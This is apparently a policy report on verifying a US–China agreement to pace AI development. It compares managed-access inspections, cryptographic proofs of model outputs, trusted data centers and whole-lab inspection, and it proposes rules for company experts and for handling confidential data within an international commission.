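Chemical inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or withhold records if it can show compliance another way. The OPCW gives a government at least 48 hours' notice before its team reaches a Schedule 2 plant. In the United States, the Commerce Department leads the host team, the officials who stay with the inspectors throughout the visit. Before the visit, these officials can help the plant's owner decide how to protect each secret. The plant's staff begin by briefing the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the plant and compare its records with the declaration. They can ask for samples and photographs, but the host's people take the photographs.

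Under the convention's rules for challenge inspections, a host may protect itself by removing papers, shrouding equipment, logging off computers, or limiting sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it kept from the inspectors is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

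Suppose an owner has covered a reactor because its design is a trade secret, and the inspectors want to know whether it makes a listed chemical. They ask the leader of the host team, who decides whether the request is reasonable. The leader might persuade the owner to offer a sample from the reactor's outlet. The inspectors test the sample only for listed chemicals, so they don't learn the recipe. If no alternative satisfies them, they can record an uncertainty about compliance. This record hurts the government more than the owner, so the host team has good reason to press a stubborn owner for another solution.

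### Counting chips and reading a log

Managed access would work well for counting chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. One tool is the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a site. A data center would give the inspecting body a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as hard to carry out now because no body has the power to demand such lists, but an agreement with a commission could create that power.

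Inspectors would then visit and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think these inspections could start immediately if governments let inspectors in. They think inspectors could also install cameras to make sure the declared chips stay where they are. The host team could switch off screens, cover the cooling design and hide the names of other customers, but the inspectors would choose which rows of racks to count.

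At a developer's office, inspectors would mostly check the workload log, using a warrant if the company refused consent. They might pick 30 jobs by number. A company engineer would open each entry on a company computer, with the names of the dataset and training script covered, and the inspectors would compare the chip-hours and dates with the sealed records. They could question the engineer but could not take copies.

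The main weakness is that covering part of a log can hide the evidence the inspectors need. At a chemical plant, inspectors can settle a question about a covered reactor by taking a sample. The script and dataset often show whether a job was capability research, and if those are covered, inspectors have no sample to take instead. The host team could describe the covered fields, but then the inspectors would be relying on the government they came to check.

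Limits on network speed could give AI inspectors something closer to the tape measure at Magna. Chips in a large training run have to exchange huge amounts of data, while sending a written answer to a customer takes very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but none of the code. The method probably needs only small changes to existing technology, but it works only at sites where the developer is willing to give up large training runs.

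Inspectors could begin managed access soon after an agreement took effect if they were willing to travel. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, a German industry association claims that many German drug inspectors are refusing to visit China because its anti-espionage law is vague enough to make an ordinary inspection a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors immunities similar to those of diplomats, and AI inspectors would need the same protection.

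### Proving which model gave an answer

Technical checks are meant to get an answer from the covered evidence without a foreign official reading it. Under the complete system that Baker and colleagues describe, a state must show that the models and outputs from its declared work were produced as stated and have the required properties, such as a passing test score. It must also show that its known data centers did no undeclared work and that it has no hidden ones.

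In 2026 the most progress was on verifying outputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular response, and named compliance with limits on the pace of AI as one possible use. The developer first commits to the model's weights by publishing a short string that fixes them, like a hash. After the model answers a prompt, FlashProve produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights lead to that output. Anyone can check the proof, and it doesn't reveal the weights. If the testing body examined a model under the same commitment, a commission could confirm that customers were getting the tested model. Comparing hashes can't confirm this, because it shows only which file a host has stored and not which one it used.

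*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, details FlashProve's limits. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with about 400 billion parameters, and handles 1,024 tokens at a time. By default, each proof checks only one token. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the random choice a model makes among likely next tokens. It also uses a version of the model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers. This version's most likely next token differs from the original's in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Unless the developer serves the whole-number version to customers, the proof describes a close copy of the model on sale.

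Proving an output takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A developer could feasibly prove a sample of its answers. Proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing it uses to serve customers. As with sealed records, the commission would have to choose which answers to prove after the developer had given them.

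Solberg's own system checks every token of a reply, as well as the sampling, on models of around 30 billion parameters. Checking takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal them. This leak rules the system out for Claude or GPT-6, but doesn't matter for models whose weights are already public, as those of many Chinese models are.

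A similar method could check the result of a safety test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model got a certain result on an evaluation the auditor chose. The developer commits to the model before seeing the auditor's challenge, so it cannot train the model to pass. Proving the result of a long test, in which a model uses tools for hours, would presumably take far more computation than proving its answers to a list of questions.

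None of these proofs shows how much compute went into a model, or whether the developer has a stronger model that it never offered for proof. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that a developer might one day be able to prove that its training compute stayed under a ceiling without revealing its code or data, but that such checks on AI chips still need research and development. A commission could therefore use proofs to check that the model on sale is the one that was tested, but not yet to check a developer's notice of a training run.

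### A data center that both sides trust

Another way to check declared work is to do some of it again. The difficulty is finding a place for this, because the checker needs the developer's model and data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a data center that both governments have verified and that can process secret data without exposing it. They would combine it with special-purpose recording devices in ordinary data centers. A check could go like this:

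1. Devices on every cable into an ordinary data center hash the traffic and give the hashes to the other government.
2. That government picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The developer sends the matching data, with the model, to the jointly trusted data center.
4. The trusted data center confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the work and compares the results.
5. Only a pass or a fail leaves the building.

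Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) present a design for the recording device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device splits the light in its optical fibres so that the developer can see everything going to the other government and confirm that it consists only of hashes. Because each side can watch the other's equipment, they do not have to agree on a processor that both trust. If 0.1% of the records were false, a random check of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. But the device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving a data center, and does not directly prevent the work.

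Repeating the work exactly is hard because tiny rounding differences can change a model's answer. One experiment ran the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model was always supposed to choose its most likely next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by giving the checker the random seed used for sampling. More than 98% of the tokens then match. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version of it. Checking also takes less computing time than generating, because the checker can process the whole text at once.

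To rule out undeclared work, a commission also needs to know how much work a data center did in total. Electricity use gives only a rough estimate. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an older Nvidia chip, the A100. They found that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. When the verifier could also repeat the declared work and impose further restrictions, the amount of hidden work that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9% of that capacity.

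If the 5.9% figure also applied to the site with 50,000 H100s, about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could remain unexplained in a 90-day quarter. That is well below 10^26 but more than twice 10^25, so a commission that lowered its threshold to catch efficient developers would also need more precise measurements.

As of late 2026, only parts of this system exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to break the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Such results would be better evidence for a commission than a designer's own assessment. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that rules on computation in data centers could not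 yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues similarly expected that states could get around the technical checks until substantial research had been done.

The main weakness is the trusted data center itself. China would have to accept that its chips, quite possibly American, contained no hidden means of sending data out, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way to establish this against a highly capable state. Some chips can already produce a signed record of the software they are running. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 specialists, notes that this requires trust in the chip's maker and that current versions generally cannot handle the largest models. The building would also hold several developers' secrets, so a security failure there would expose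 much more than an inspector could memorise from a log.

### Inspectors who read almost everything

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argue that governments do not need to wait for any of this technology. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American inspectors would work inside Chinese developers and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. Inspectors could read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and compute records. They could also visit offices and data centers and question employees.

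To check a cap on capability research, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute. They would read the code and messages about each job to learn its purpose, and ask the engineer about anything still unclear. They could also check limits that FLOP totals do not capture, such as how long AI agents may work without supervision or which skills a developer may improve after pretraining.

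Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record a great deal, including employees' screens and keystrokes, so a company could set up access by giving inspectors permission to read its records. Whole-lab inspection is therefore the quickest option technically. But no team could read all the messages of a company with thousands of employees, so AI agents would do much of the searching, either the company's own or trusted outside ones. Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to rely on Claude to look for violations by Anthropic, and Anthropic would not want a Chinese model reading its code. The two sides would need a system they both trusted, and whole-lab inspection was supposed to avoid much the same problem.

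Even complete access to known companies would not reveal a secret one, so Choussat and Khoja would also use chip makers' records, satellite images and data on electricity use.

### Whether spies could get the same secrets

A developer may object that inspection would show its rivals' government how it builds its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspection would not change much, because the government could find out anyway. Researchers move between companies, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. A state can also bribe or coerce employees and break into networks. The secrets of any country that raced ahead would therefore soon reach its rival.

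That argument is fairly convincing for ideas, since a better training method may fit on a page and hundreds of employees may know it. It is less convincing for model weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain that Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, so copying anything as large as a model would take a long time. The defence has a gap, because the servers must send customers about a terabyte of output a day, but it slows theft and gives the company more time to notice. The disputes over distillation also suggest that theft has limits, since a developer with a copy of a rival's weights would have little need to train on the rival's outputs.

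Stolen information is also incomplete. A spy gets only what one employee or one compromised account can reach, and may not know which of several methods in the files the company uses. An inspector could ask the engineer who chose the method, and could read about the experiments that failed, which might save a rival even more compute. An inspector would also have continuing access, whereas a company can close a leak once it finds it.

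Inspectors with lawful access would also see information unrelated to the limits on AI. Choussat and Khoja compare their view to that of the company's chief information security officer, who knows how the company protects its weights and which weaknesses it has not yet fixed. A government with that knowledge could steal weights much more easily. Even if the argument from theft is right about how much leaks today, inspection could therefore make theft more complete.

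Company messages contain personal information too, including employees' health, pay and family problems. An engineer at an American developer who has relatives in China would have good reason to fear a Chinese official reading those messages. Disclosing customer conversations would expose outsiders, such as hospital patients or a law firm's clients, who never agreed to it.

The parties could exclude security systems, personnel files and customer conversations, and let inspectors read everything else on company computers. But someone would have to decide whether a message about a security flaw in a training cluster counted as research or security. The host team would again be involved in deciding what inspectors could see, making whole-lab inspection a permissive form of managed access.

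### Which check for which duty

The table compares the three approaches as they stood in late 2026.

| What the commission has to check | Managed access | Technical proofs | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at a declared site | Good: inspectors count them | Not needed | Good, but reveals far more than necessary |
| Size of a declared training run | Fair: inspectors compare selected log entries with chips and dates | Pilots only, and needs a trusted data center | Good |
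| No other large run at declared sites | Fair; good where slow connections rule out large runs | Promising, but probably years away | Good |
| Cap on capability research | Poor: the covered fields often show the purpose | Poor: repeating a job shows what ran but not why | Best |
| Model on sale is the tested one | Fair: the host calculates the hash in front of inspectors | Closest to practical use | Good, but excessive |
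| Test result | Good if inspectors watch the test | Possible for simple tests | Good |
| No hidden data centers | None | None | None without chip records and intelligence |

Managed access is the best starting point for verifying a notice of large training runs. Inspectors can count chips and compare selected log entries with the sealed records without seeing the code. They could still miss a run whose log entries were false but consistent, so the parties should fund pilots of the trusted data center from the first year. Verifying a test before release exposes even less company data. Inspectors could watch the test and record the commitment to the model's weights, and the developer could then prove that a small sample of its answers to customers came from the same model.

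The cap on capability research is the only duty for which whole-lab inspection offers something the other approaches cannot, because inspectors have to read about research to judge its purpose. A developer is more likely to allow this if the readers come from its own government or from an independent body, as they did at Anthropic in October, when they came from METR. Foreign inspectors could choose which jobs the readers examined and question them about their conclusions, without seeing the code. The other government would then have to trust the readers to be honest, which may be enough between allies but probably not between the United States and China. If those two will not let each other's inspectors read research logs, they should agree on limits that inspectors can check from chips, dates and connections, instead of a cap on capability research.

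## Bringing company experts into the sessions

If inspectors find 70 million chip-hours that a data center's records do not explain, the two delegations still have to work out what happened. The chips may have stood idle because of a faulty network switch, or they may have trained a model that nobody declared. The engineers who ran the site are most likely to know, but their employer has an interest in the answer, and they may hear information in the commission that the employer would want.

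### Four roles

A developer's employee could take part in four ways. The table proposes limits for each.

| Role | May see | May say | May tell the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the delegation | Whatever the delegation sees, including the other party's data | What the government's instructions allow | Nothing without written permission |
| Member of a technical group | Draft methods and sample records without company names | Own technical opinion | The methods, once both governments adopt them |
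| Adviser outside the room | The questions and positions that officials choose to share | Advice to officials only | Which records the government wants, and by when |
| Witness for one item | The question and the company's own records | Facts about the company | What the witness was asked and answered |

The parties should be much more reluctant to appoint a company employee as a delegate than to call one as a witness, because a delegate hears everything in the sessions, while a witness provides information and learns very little from them.

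Telecommunications provides working examples of several roles for company experts. Before each World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments agree how to use radio frequencies, a committee of more than 40 industry representatives drafts recommendations for the US position. The Federal Communications Commission then reconciles these recommendations with the views of other federal agencies, and the State Department submits the result, according to Calabrese (2026) of the think tank New America. The companies do this work outside the conference sessions. Koh (2026), in *Written Testimony of Grace Koh*, calls the preparation a complex national undertaking that needs technical analysis from both agencies and companies.

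GAO's *Postal and Telecommunications Sector Representation in International Organizations* (1998), a study by Congress's audit office, found that telecom companies have also sat on the delegations themselves, in this case US delegations to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that runs these conferences. It also reported concern that a multinational could have employees on more than one country's delegation. An AI commission would face the same problem because Microsoft and Nvidia do business in so many countries. The simplest rule would let each corporate group advise only one party.

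### What US law allows

The State Department decides who sits on an American delegation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976) reproduces the State Department's 1975 policy. Under that policy, every delegate had to be indispensable and represented the United States rather than an agency or organisation. Companies were to make nearly all their contribution before the delegation left the country. The policy covered meetings of three or more governments, so it would not strictly apply to a two-government commission, but its approach is sensible for that setting too.

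The State Department's 1979 guidelines require it to publish a list of delegations with private-sector members. The department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1996) gives the list for 1995. For an AI commission, publishing the list promptly could reveal which developer was in trouble, since a company's engineers would probably attend when the commission was discussing that company. Congress could let the department delay publication.

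The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when officials set up or use a group of outsiders to obtain collective advice. The group needs a charter and a balanced membership, and it normally has to announce its meetings and hold them in public. The act doesn't cover meetings at which officials want individual opinions instead of a consensus, according to *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure. An American commissioner could therefore ask one engineer each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their individual opinions of a Chinese declaration without a charter. If the three met every month and produced joint recommendations, they would probably need one.

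The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, is a bigger obstacle. It bars government employees from taking a substantial part in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer. The statute also covers special government employees, whom an agency appoints for up to 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. If State appointed an Anthropic engineer for one session, the engineer could not work on a question about Anthropic. The engineer might not be able to discuss the FLOP threshold for notices either, because a matter can count as particular when it concerns a small, identifiable group of companies. Officials can grant waivers, but they would struggle to justify one for somebody with millions of dollars in company shares.

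Advisers who openly represent a company do not fall under the statute. ACUS explains that guidance from 1982 treats outsiders as special government employees if an agency picks them for their personal qualifications, but not if it picks them to speak for an organisation. An Nvidia engineer whom State invites for her knowledge of chips must therefore have no stake in the matter, while a colleague invited to argue Nvidia's case may have a large one. This distinction suits the four roles fairly well, though it seems strange at first, because everyone can discount what a company's witness says, whereas a delegate speaks for the United States and should have no stake in the outcome.

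A developer could not get round the statute by giving an engineer a year's leave to join the delegation if the engineer expected to return. The State Department's ethics memo *Seeking Employment and Post Government Restrictions* (2024) states that employees cannot work on particular matters affecting a company where they are seeking a job. The promise of an old job back is a closer tie than a job application. To work on matters affecting the developer, the engineer would have to resign with no agreement to return and sell any shares in the company.

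### Clearances, step by step

A witness does not need a security clearance to explain her own company's training run, because her knowledge of it is not normally classified. But she needs one to hear why the government is asking if the reason comes from classified intelligence, such as satellite images or a spy's report. Advisers would often need to know the reason, and delegates almost always would.

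The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of the checks. For a company that takes on classified work, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance sponsors the company. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, quotes the rule that a company cannot apply on its own behalf.
2. The company seeks a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company itself may have access to secrets. It names a senior manager and appoints US citizens to run its security and its programme against insider threats, according to the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces. The government investigates these people.
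3. The company declares its foreign interests on a form described in DCSA's *Mitigation Process*. If they could give foreigners influence over classified work, the company has to negotiate safeguards. Cooley GO's *Facility security clearance basics*, from a law firm, lists options from a board resolution to a proxy agreement, in which approved Americans exercise the foreign owners' votes. Negotiating these makes the process longer.
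4. The expert fills in a long questionnaire, DCSA investigates, and officials decide whether the expert is eligible.
5. The expert signs a nondisclosure agreement. Even then, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, the expert may see classified information only with a need to know it, so clearance for one compliance question would not open the file on another.

The third step could be slow for AI developers, several of which have raised billions from foreign investors. DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances, but Jones reports that the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. Developers that already do classified work for the Pentagon would be further along in the process.

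For individuals, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports average times that DCSA presented in 2026 for employees of defence contractors:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter times for the investigation alone: 40 days for cases that include Secret and 60 for those that include Top Secret. These figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases, and they include people other than contractors. If contractors' investigations took as long as everyone else's, the slowest tenth of Top Secret investigations would have to average about 430 days to bring the overall average up to 97. Foreign relatives and foreign travel tend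 to slow an investigation, so AI researchers may well be common in that slowest tenth.

Delays could also get worse before they get better. The same progress report shows pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

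If a commission had a seven-day deadline for urgent questions, as START I's did, it could not wait six months for the right engineer to be cleared, so each developer should have several people cleared before the first session. Interim clearances would help, though agencies do not have to grant them. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers wider access to the government's vetting programmes to improve the developers' security. Wider access would also give delegations a pool of vetted people to call on.

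Many of the best researchers at American developers are foreign nationals. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* explains that foreign nationals cannot get a security clearance. They can at most receive a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project, and ends with it. If the person who designed a disputed training run is Chinese, American officials could take their account in writing and have a cleared colleague present it. A technical group that worked only with unclassified material could include foreign nationals. They may already attend the State Department's telecommunications advisory committee and join the discussion under the chair's instructions, according to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

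The meeting place also affects who can come. When China looked likely to host the next radio conference, a former US telecoms official warned that most federal officials could not attend and that even company delegates would need "burner phones and burner computers" (Communications Daily, *Next WRC Likely in China Undermining US Positions*, 2025). A developer would be even more reluctant to send an engineer whose laptop could access its model weights. Geneva would be safer, as it was for the Standing Consultative Commission, although engineers should leave their work laptops at home there too.

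### Trade advisers who may attend but not speak

Industry advisers have had access to secret American trade papers for half a century. Congress created the system in the Trade Act of 1974, and the current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties § 2155*. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which leads American trade negotiations, runs the advisory committees with the U.S. Department of Commerce. Their *Industry Trade Advisory Committees Operations Manual* (2018) explains how the system works in practice. In 2018 there were 14 committees with more than 350 members.

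A member must be a US citizen who represents an American company or other organisation and is not registered as a foreign agent. If foreigners own 10% or more of the company, the nominee must show that it is not under foreign control. A company normally gets only one seat on a committee. Members are unpaid, cannot send a substitute, and serve only as long as Commerce and USTR want them. They count as representatives, so the conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees do not apply to them.

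Every member needs a Secret clearance from Commerce, even if they already have a clearance from another agency. New members can start with temporary approval after a preliminary check. Members can then learn what the United States hopes to win, what it would settle for, and how much leverage officials think each side has. They may read classified papers only on government premises, and any notes they take from a classified briefing count as copies. The papers never go to the company, so it doesn't need a place to store them. An AI commission could use the same arrangement, which might spare most developers from needing a facility clearance.

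Members often need to consult colleagues who have no clearance, but they are not allowed to reveal anything classified. For trade-sensitive information, which is less secret, the manual advises them to avoid specifics, broaden the question and make it hypothetical. That may work for a steel executive asking colleagues about tariffs, but not for an OpenAI engineer asking how someone might lose track of 70 million chip-hours, because the engineer's colleagues would know how few companies had that many.

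The rules also protect companies from one another. If a company gives the government a trade secret in confidence, only designated officials and certain members of Congress and their staff may see it. Other advisers can see combined figures if these do not identify a company. Advisers get no exemption from antitrust law, so fixing prices at a committee meeting is as illegal as it is anywhere else.

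The head of a US delegation can bring private-sector advisers to international meetings, but they "may not speak or negotiate for the United States". The US Trade Representative can reject their advice but must tell them about any significant departures from it. The president must also seek private-sector advice on how existing agreements are working, including when the government prepares for a dispute panel. A commissioner preparing to answer a compliance question would need similar help.

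The manual is a rulebook, so it doesn't record how well members keep secrets. But Congress broadened the committees' role in 1979 and 1988 and renewed the duty to consult them in 2015, which it probably wouldn't have done if leaks had regularly ruined negotiations. A more serious concern is that the system may not suit disputes about one company. A trade adviser is supposed to argue for an industry, and officials expect some bias. If a developer's employee helped officials judge whether a rival had broken the agreement, the employee's bias could decide the case.

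### Aircraft makers and their own accidents

Aviation has long relied on companies to help investigate accidents that may be their own fault. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can each appoint an accredited representative, usually an official from their own accident investigation body.

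The representative can bring advisers, including the manufacturer's engineers, who work under the representative's supervision. They can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. In return, they must give the lead investigators all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal findings without the lead country's consent.

The United States and China have used this arrangement. After a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 crashed in southern China in March 2022, China led the investigation and an American team joined it, with advisers from Boeing. But the Americans could not make China publish the result, and three years later China had still not released a final report.

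An AI commission could copy the chain of responsibility. If China questioned one of OpenAI's training runs, OpenAI's engineers would advise the American commissioner. The commissioner would decide what the engineers could tell the Chinese delegation and would be responsible for the accuracy of what they said. OpenAI would have no separate channel to the Chinese government.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) involves companies through its party system. A company that joins an investigation as a party supplies experts and receives information as it emerges. It signs an agreement not to release that information without the board's approval. The board relies on parties to establish facts, but keeps them out of the analysis and decides the probable cause alone.

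Boeing broke the agreement in 2024. On 5 January a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 Max 9 over Portland, Oregon, and Boeing signed the agreement two days later. On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice president, gave journalists information that the board had not published and speculated about the cause. Two days later the board wrote to Boeing's chief executive that part of what Lund had said was either inaccurate or new to the board (NTSB, 2024), which meant that Boeing had misinformed the press, withheld information from investigators, or both. The board also criticised Boeing's chief engineer for saying a week earlier that a different incident, still under investigation, had nothing to do with design or manufacturing. The letter was the board's second warning to Boeing that year.

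In *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said it had considered removing Boeing from the investigation but had decided to keep it as a party and stop giving it the information that investigators produced. The board also said that it would subpoena company witnesses for a hearing in August, where Boeing could not question other participants, and that it had notified the Justice Department.

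The US National Transportation Safety Board could not fine Boeing. According to ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation*, the board may have kept the company as a party because it needed the expertise of Boeing's employees. A commission would be in the same position with a developer, because nobody else could explain the developer's training runs. The board handled this well by ending the early access to information that Boeing had as a party, while still requiring it to supply witnesses.

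### Draft duties for a company expert

The implementing statute could impose duties like these on company experts and their employers:

1. **Secrecy.** An expert may not tell anyone, including the employer, what he or she learned through the commission, unless the head of the delegation has approved the message in writing. This duty never expires.
2. **The employer's part.** An employer may not ask for such information or use it, and may not punish an expert for truthful evidence.
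3. **Later work.** An expert who has seen another company's confidential data may not work on competing products or plans that the data could help, at any company, for 12 months.
4. **Recusal.** An expert leaves whenever the delegation or commission discusses a question about the expert's employer, and may return only as a witness.
5. **Interests.** Before each session, an expert declares shares, options, job offers and family ties to any developer, cloud provider or chip maker.
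6. **Penalties.** An expert who knowingly discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison, as an official does under the chemical weapons act. An employer that uses the information pays a fine linked to its revenue and loses access to briefings, but must still send witnesses.

The secrecy clause must still allow ordinary cooperation. If the commission wants a training log by Friday, someone has to tell the company. The delegation should send that request itself, so that an engineer does not have to decide what a manager is allowed to know.

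The limit on later work is necessary because experts cannot forget what they have seen. Federal law already bars some former officials, for a year, from using restricted information to advise others about an ongoing treaty negotiation, but it does not cover an engineer who uses a rival's method to build a better model. Most training secrets would be out of date after twelve months, but a limit that long would also keep researchers out of the fastest-moving part of the field, and few good ones would volunteer. The clause therefore applies only to experts who have seen another company's data, which most witnesses and technical group members never would. The limit should be in a federal statute because California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for competitors.

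Recusal rules are hard to draft. An Anthropic expert should clearly leave when the commission is discussing Anthropic. But Anthropic also gains if the commission finds against OpenAI, and if competitors' experts also had to leave, no company experts would remain. A compromise would let the Anthropic expert explain how large training runs usually work, without seeing OpenAI's data or advising on whether OpenAI complied. A government expert would then apply the explanation to the case.

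The statute should also punish lying to the other delegation. Existing federal law on false statements covers matters within the jurisdiction of the US government, and a lawyer could argue that an answer to a Chinese official in Geneva falls outside that jurisdiction. Without a clear penalty, the Chinese delegation would have little reason to believe an American company witness.

### Whether to admit companies at all

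The government could avoid most of these rules by excluding companies from the commission. The best reason to exclude them is the risk of capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. McCormick (2007), in *Private sector influence in the International Telecommunication Union*, argues that power over the union's standards passed from states to companies. The union let the members of a study group approve the standards they had written, and most of those members came from the private sector. Companies could gain similar power over an AI technical group if developers wrote the rule for converting chips into H100-equivalents. A small change in the conversion ratio could bring a company under a limit and would be much harder to spot than a leak.

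Industry can also dominate when it only advises. GAO's *Role of the Private Sector in International Commodity Negotiations Needs Revision* (1978) found that private advisers performed an important service in talks on agricultural commodities, but that almost all came from industry. The government may also choose advisers for the wrong reasons. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported that officials had dropped company experts from a US telecoms delegation because of their campaign contributions. An administration that could choose which AI developers advised it could easily use those positions to reward political supporters.

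Giving one operator a privileged seat can draw complaints from its competitors, as it did with the US Postal Service. According to the 1998 GAO report, the Postal Service led the American delegation to the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. Private delivery companies complained that this gave it an unfair advantage, and they asked unsuccessfully for a place on the delegation to the union's 1994 congress. The Postal Service answered that the union's decisions bound only postal administrations. An AI developer could not give that answer if a commission's limits also applied to its competitors.

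The best reason to admit company experts is that the government has too few of its own. Hiring more takes time even when people want the jobs. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, was rebuilding after staff cuts the year before, and about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

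But better hiring would solve only part of the problem. A government can hire people who understand chips and training well enough to judge whether a developer's explanation is plausible, or borrow them from universities and national laboratories. Only the developer's staff, however, can explain why, for example, half the chips at one site were idle for three weeks in March.

The delegation should therefore include no current employee of a developer. Company engineers should appear as witnesses, and officials should check their testimony against the cloud provider's records. Technical groups can include company staff if officials write the final text and the groups include at least as many independent experts. In the first years, when the government has the fewest experts, commissioners will have to consult company engineers more often than they would like. They should ask engineers at two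 competing developers the same technical question separately, so that a misleading answer from one company is easier to spot.

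## Handling rules for company data inside the commission

The secrecy duties that bind company experts do not protect the documents the commission keeps after the experts leave. Once a government declares a developer's training run, the other delegation has the developer's name, the FLOP total and the dates. That delegation may later open sealed records or hear a witness explain them. The agreement therefore needs rules on who may read company data, where and for how long.

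Three international bodies already handle the secrets of companies from rival states. The OPCW's rules are in the chemical weapons treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* and in a longer policy by the OPCW (2017). The IAEA protects industrial secrets under its standard safeguards agreement, which governs its inspections in most countries. The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes through panels that work like temporary courts. The WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* reproduces the special rules that one panel wrote in 2012 for a dispute over subsidies to Airbus.

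| | OPCW | IAEA | WTO aircraft panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who marks the data | The state that supplies them, at one of three levels | Safeguards data are confidential by default; the state can single out sensitive designs | The government that files them, at one of two levels; the panel settles objections |
| Who may read them | Staff who need them; other governments get parts of the declarations | Staff who need them, and the agency's governing board | Named people, at most 50 a side for the most sensitive data |
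| Where they are | The Hague, but the most sensitive can stay at the plant | Vienna, but sensitive designs can stay in the country | Geneva, and an office of the filing government on the other side's territory |
| How long the duty lasts | Staff contracts run five years past employment | No end date | No end date |
| What follows a breach | Investigation, discipline, possible loss of immunity, and a disputes commission | Mainly staff discipline | A ruling by the panel, with no set penalties |

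### Three levels at the OPCW

The OPCW calls a document "restricted" if a leak would harm the interests of a company, a state or the convention. It is "protected" if the damage could be substantial and "highly protected" if it would be serious. Unpublished information about a production process might be protected, for example, and a list of customers with the quantities each bought might be highly protected. If a document arrives unmarked, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and consults the state that sent it.

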